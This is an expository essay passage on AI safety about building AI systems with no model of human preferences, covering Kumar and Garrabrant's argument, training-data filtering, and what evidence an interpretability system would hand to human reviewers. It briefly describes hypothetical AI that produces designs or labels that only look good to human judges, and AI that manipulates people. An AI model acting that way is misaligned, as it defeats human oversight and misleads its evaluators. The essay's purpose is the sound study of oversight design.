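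### AI that knows little about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant suggest putting more effort into AI systems that contain no model of what people want, think or approve of. Their main argument is that human judgment is then an independent check on the AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a transit system and people judge the design by how good it looks. If the AI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good, but an AI that can predict what people approve of may have found a design that only looks good.

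They add that a system with a good model of people is close to one that can manipulate them, and that a bug would be more dangerous in a system that knows what people value. A bug that reversed such a system's goal could make it pursue what people most want to avoid.

The argument about independent checks applies to interpretability too. A language model that writes labels has learned what sounds convincing to people. A system without that knowledge could still make mistakes, but it could not make them sound plausible.

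Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to define a useful task without referring to people, and that even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever designed it. Critics add that people can make an AI safer by judging how it reasons as well as what it produces. Those judgments teach the system about people, so a strict ban on human models would rule out one of the main methods of oversight. A capable system with goals in the outside world might also start learning about people once they affected its plans. Defenders can answer that the proposal is meant for limited scientific work, where the system would have less reason to study people.

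Such a system would also be hard to train. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) shows that developers can leave a subject out of the training data. Its researchers removed text related to biological threats with a list of blocked terms and then a classifier. In the last stage of training, one such filter replaced about 5% of the documents. Barez and colleagues report that 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data remained resistant even after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject. But removing knowledge of people would mean removing most human writing, including much of science, since papers also describe what their authors thought and why. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest program-generated virtual environments as an alternative source of training data.

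Giving the finished system another model's activations would undo some of this work, because the system could form a model of people from them without knowing any words for what it had learned. Claude 3 Sonnet has features for Margaret Thatcher, flattery and gender bias, and related features tend to have similar decoder vectors. Researchers have also recovered the content of emails from embeddings alone, as described earlier.

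One way to reduce the risk is to let ordinary programs handle the activations. Training a dictionary, calculating attributions and running ablations require no intelligence beyond what people have already written into the code. The AI could then use summaries, such as edge weights and ablation results, to propose better decompositions, experiments or algorithms. The summaries would still contain some information about people, but probably less than the activations do.

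### What the system would have to hand over

The system could rank features by influence or by how much they differ between two models. It would have to leave the decision about which of them suggest deception, bias or danger to people, or to a language model that knows about people. Using a language model would bring back the problem of convincing mistakes, so people would need access to the evidence as well as the labels. For each feature, the handover should contain:

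- The exact model and dictionary, since the same feature number may mean something else in a dictionary trained from another seed.
- Passages where the feature is active, at all strengths, and similar passages where it isn't. The system can give their positions in a coded file, and someone with the original text can look them up.
- The feature's effects on the output, including whether each one is positive or negative, and the results of any failed predictions.
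- The reconstruction error on those passages, which shows how much the dictionary missed.
- The rule that selected the feature, the number of features considered, and a random sample of the rejected ones.

The random sample is the only protection against a ranking that consistently overlooks what people care about, and it is limited. Suppose people read a random 100 of a million rejected features and find nothing worrying. They can then be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the rejected features, or about 30,000, are worrying, because $0.97^{100}$ is just under 0.05.

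People can send judgments back to the system without explaining them. If they mark 1,000 passages as deceptive or not, the system can train a probe on the marks, even though it receives only a 1 or a 0 for each passage. These marks carry at most 1,000 bits, which is little compared with a written explanation, but they show which differences people care about. The system could combine this with whatever it has already learned about people from the activations.
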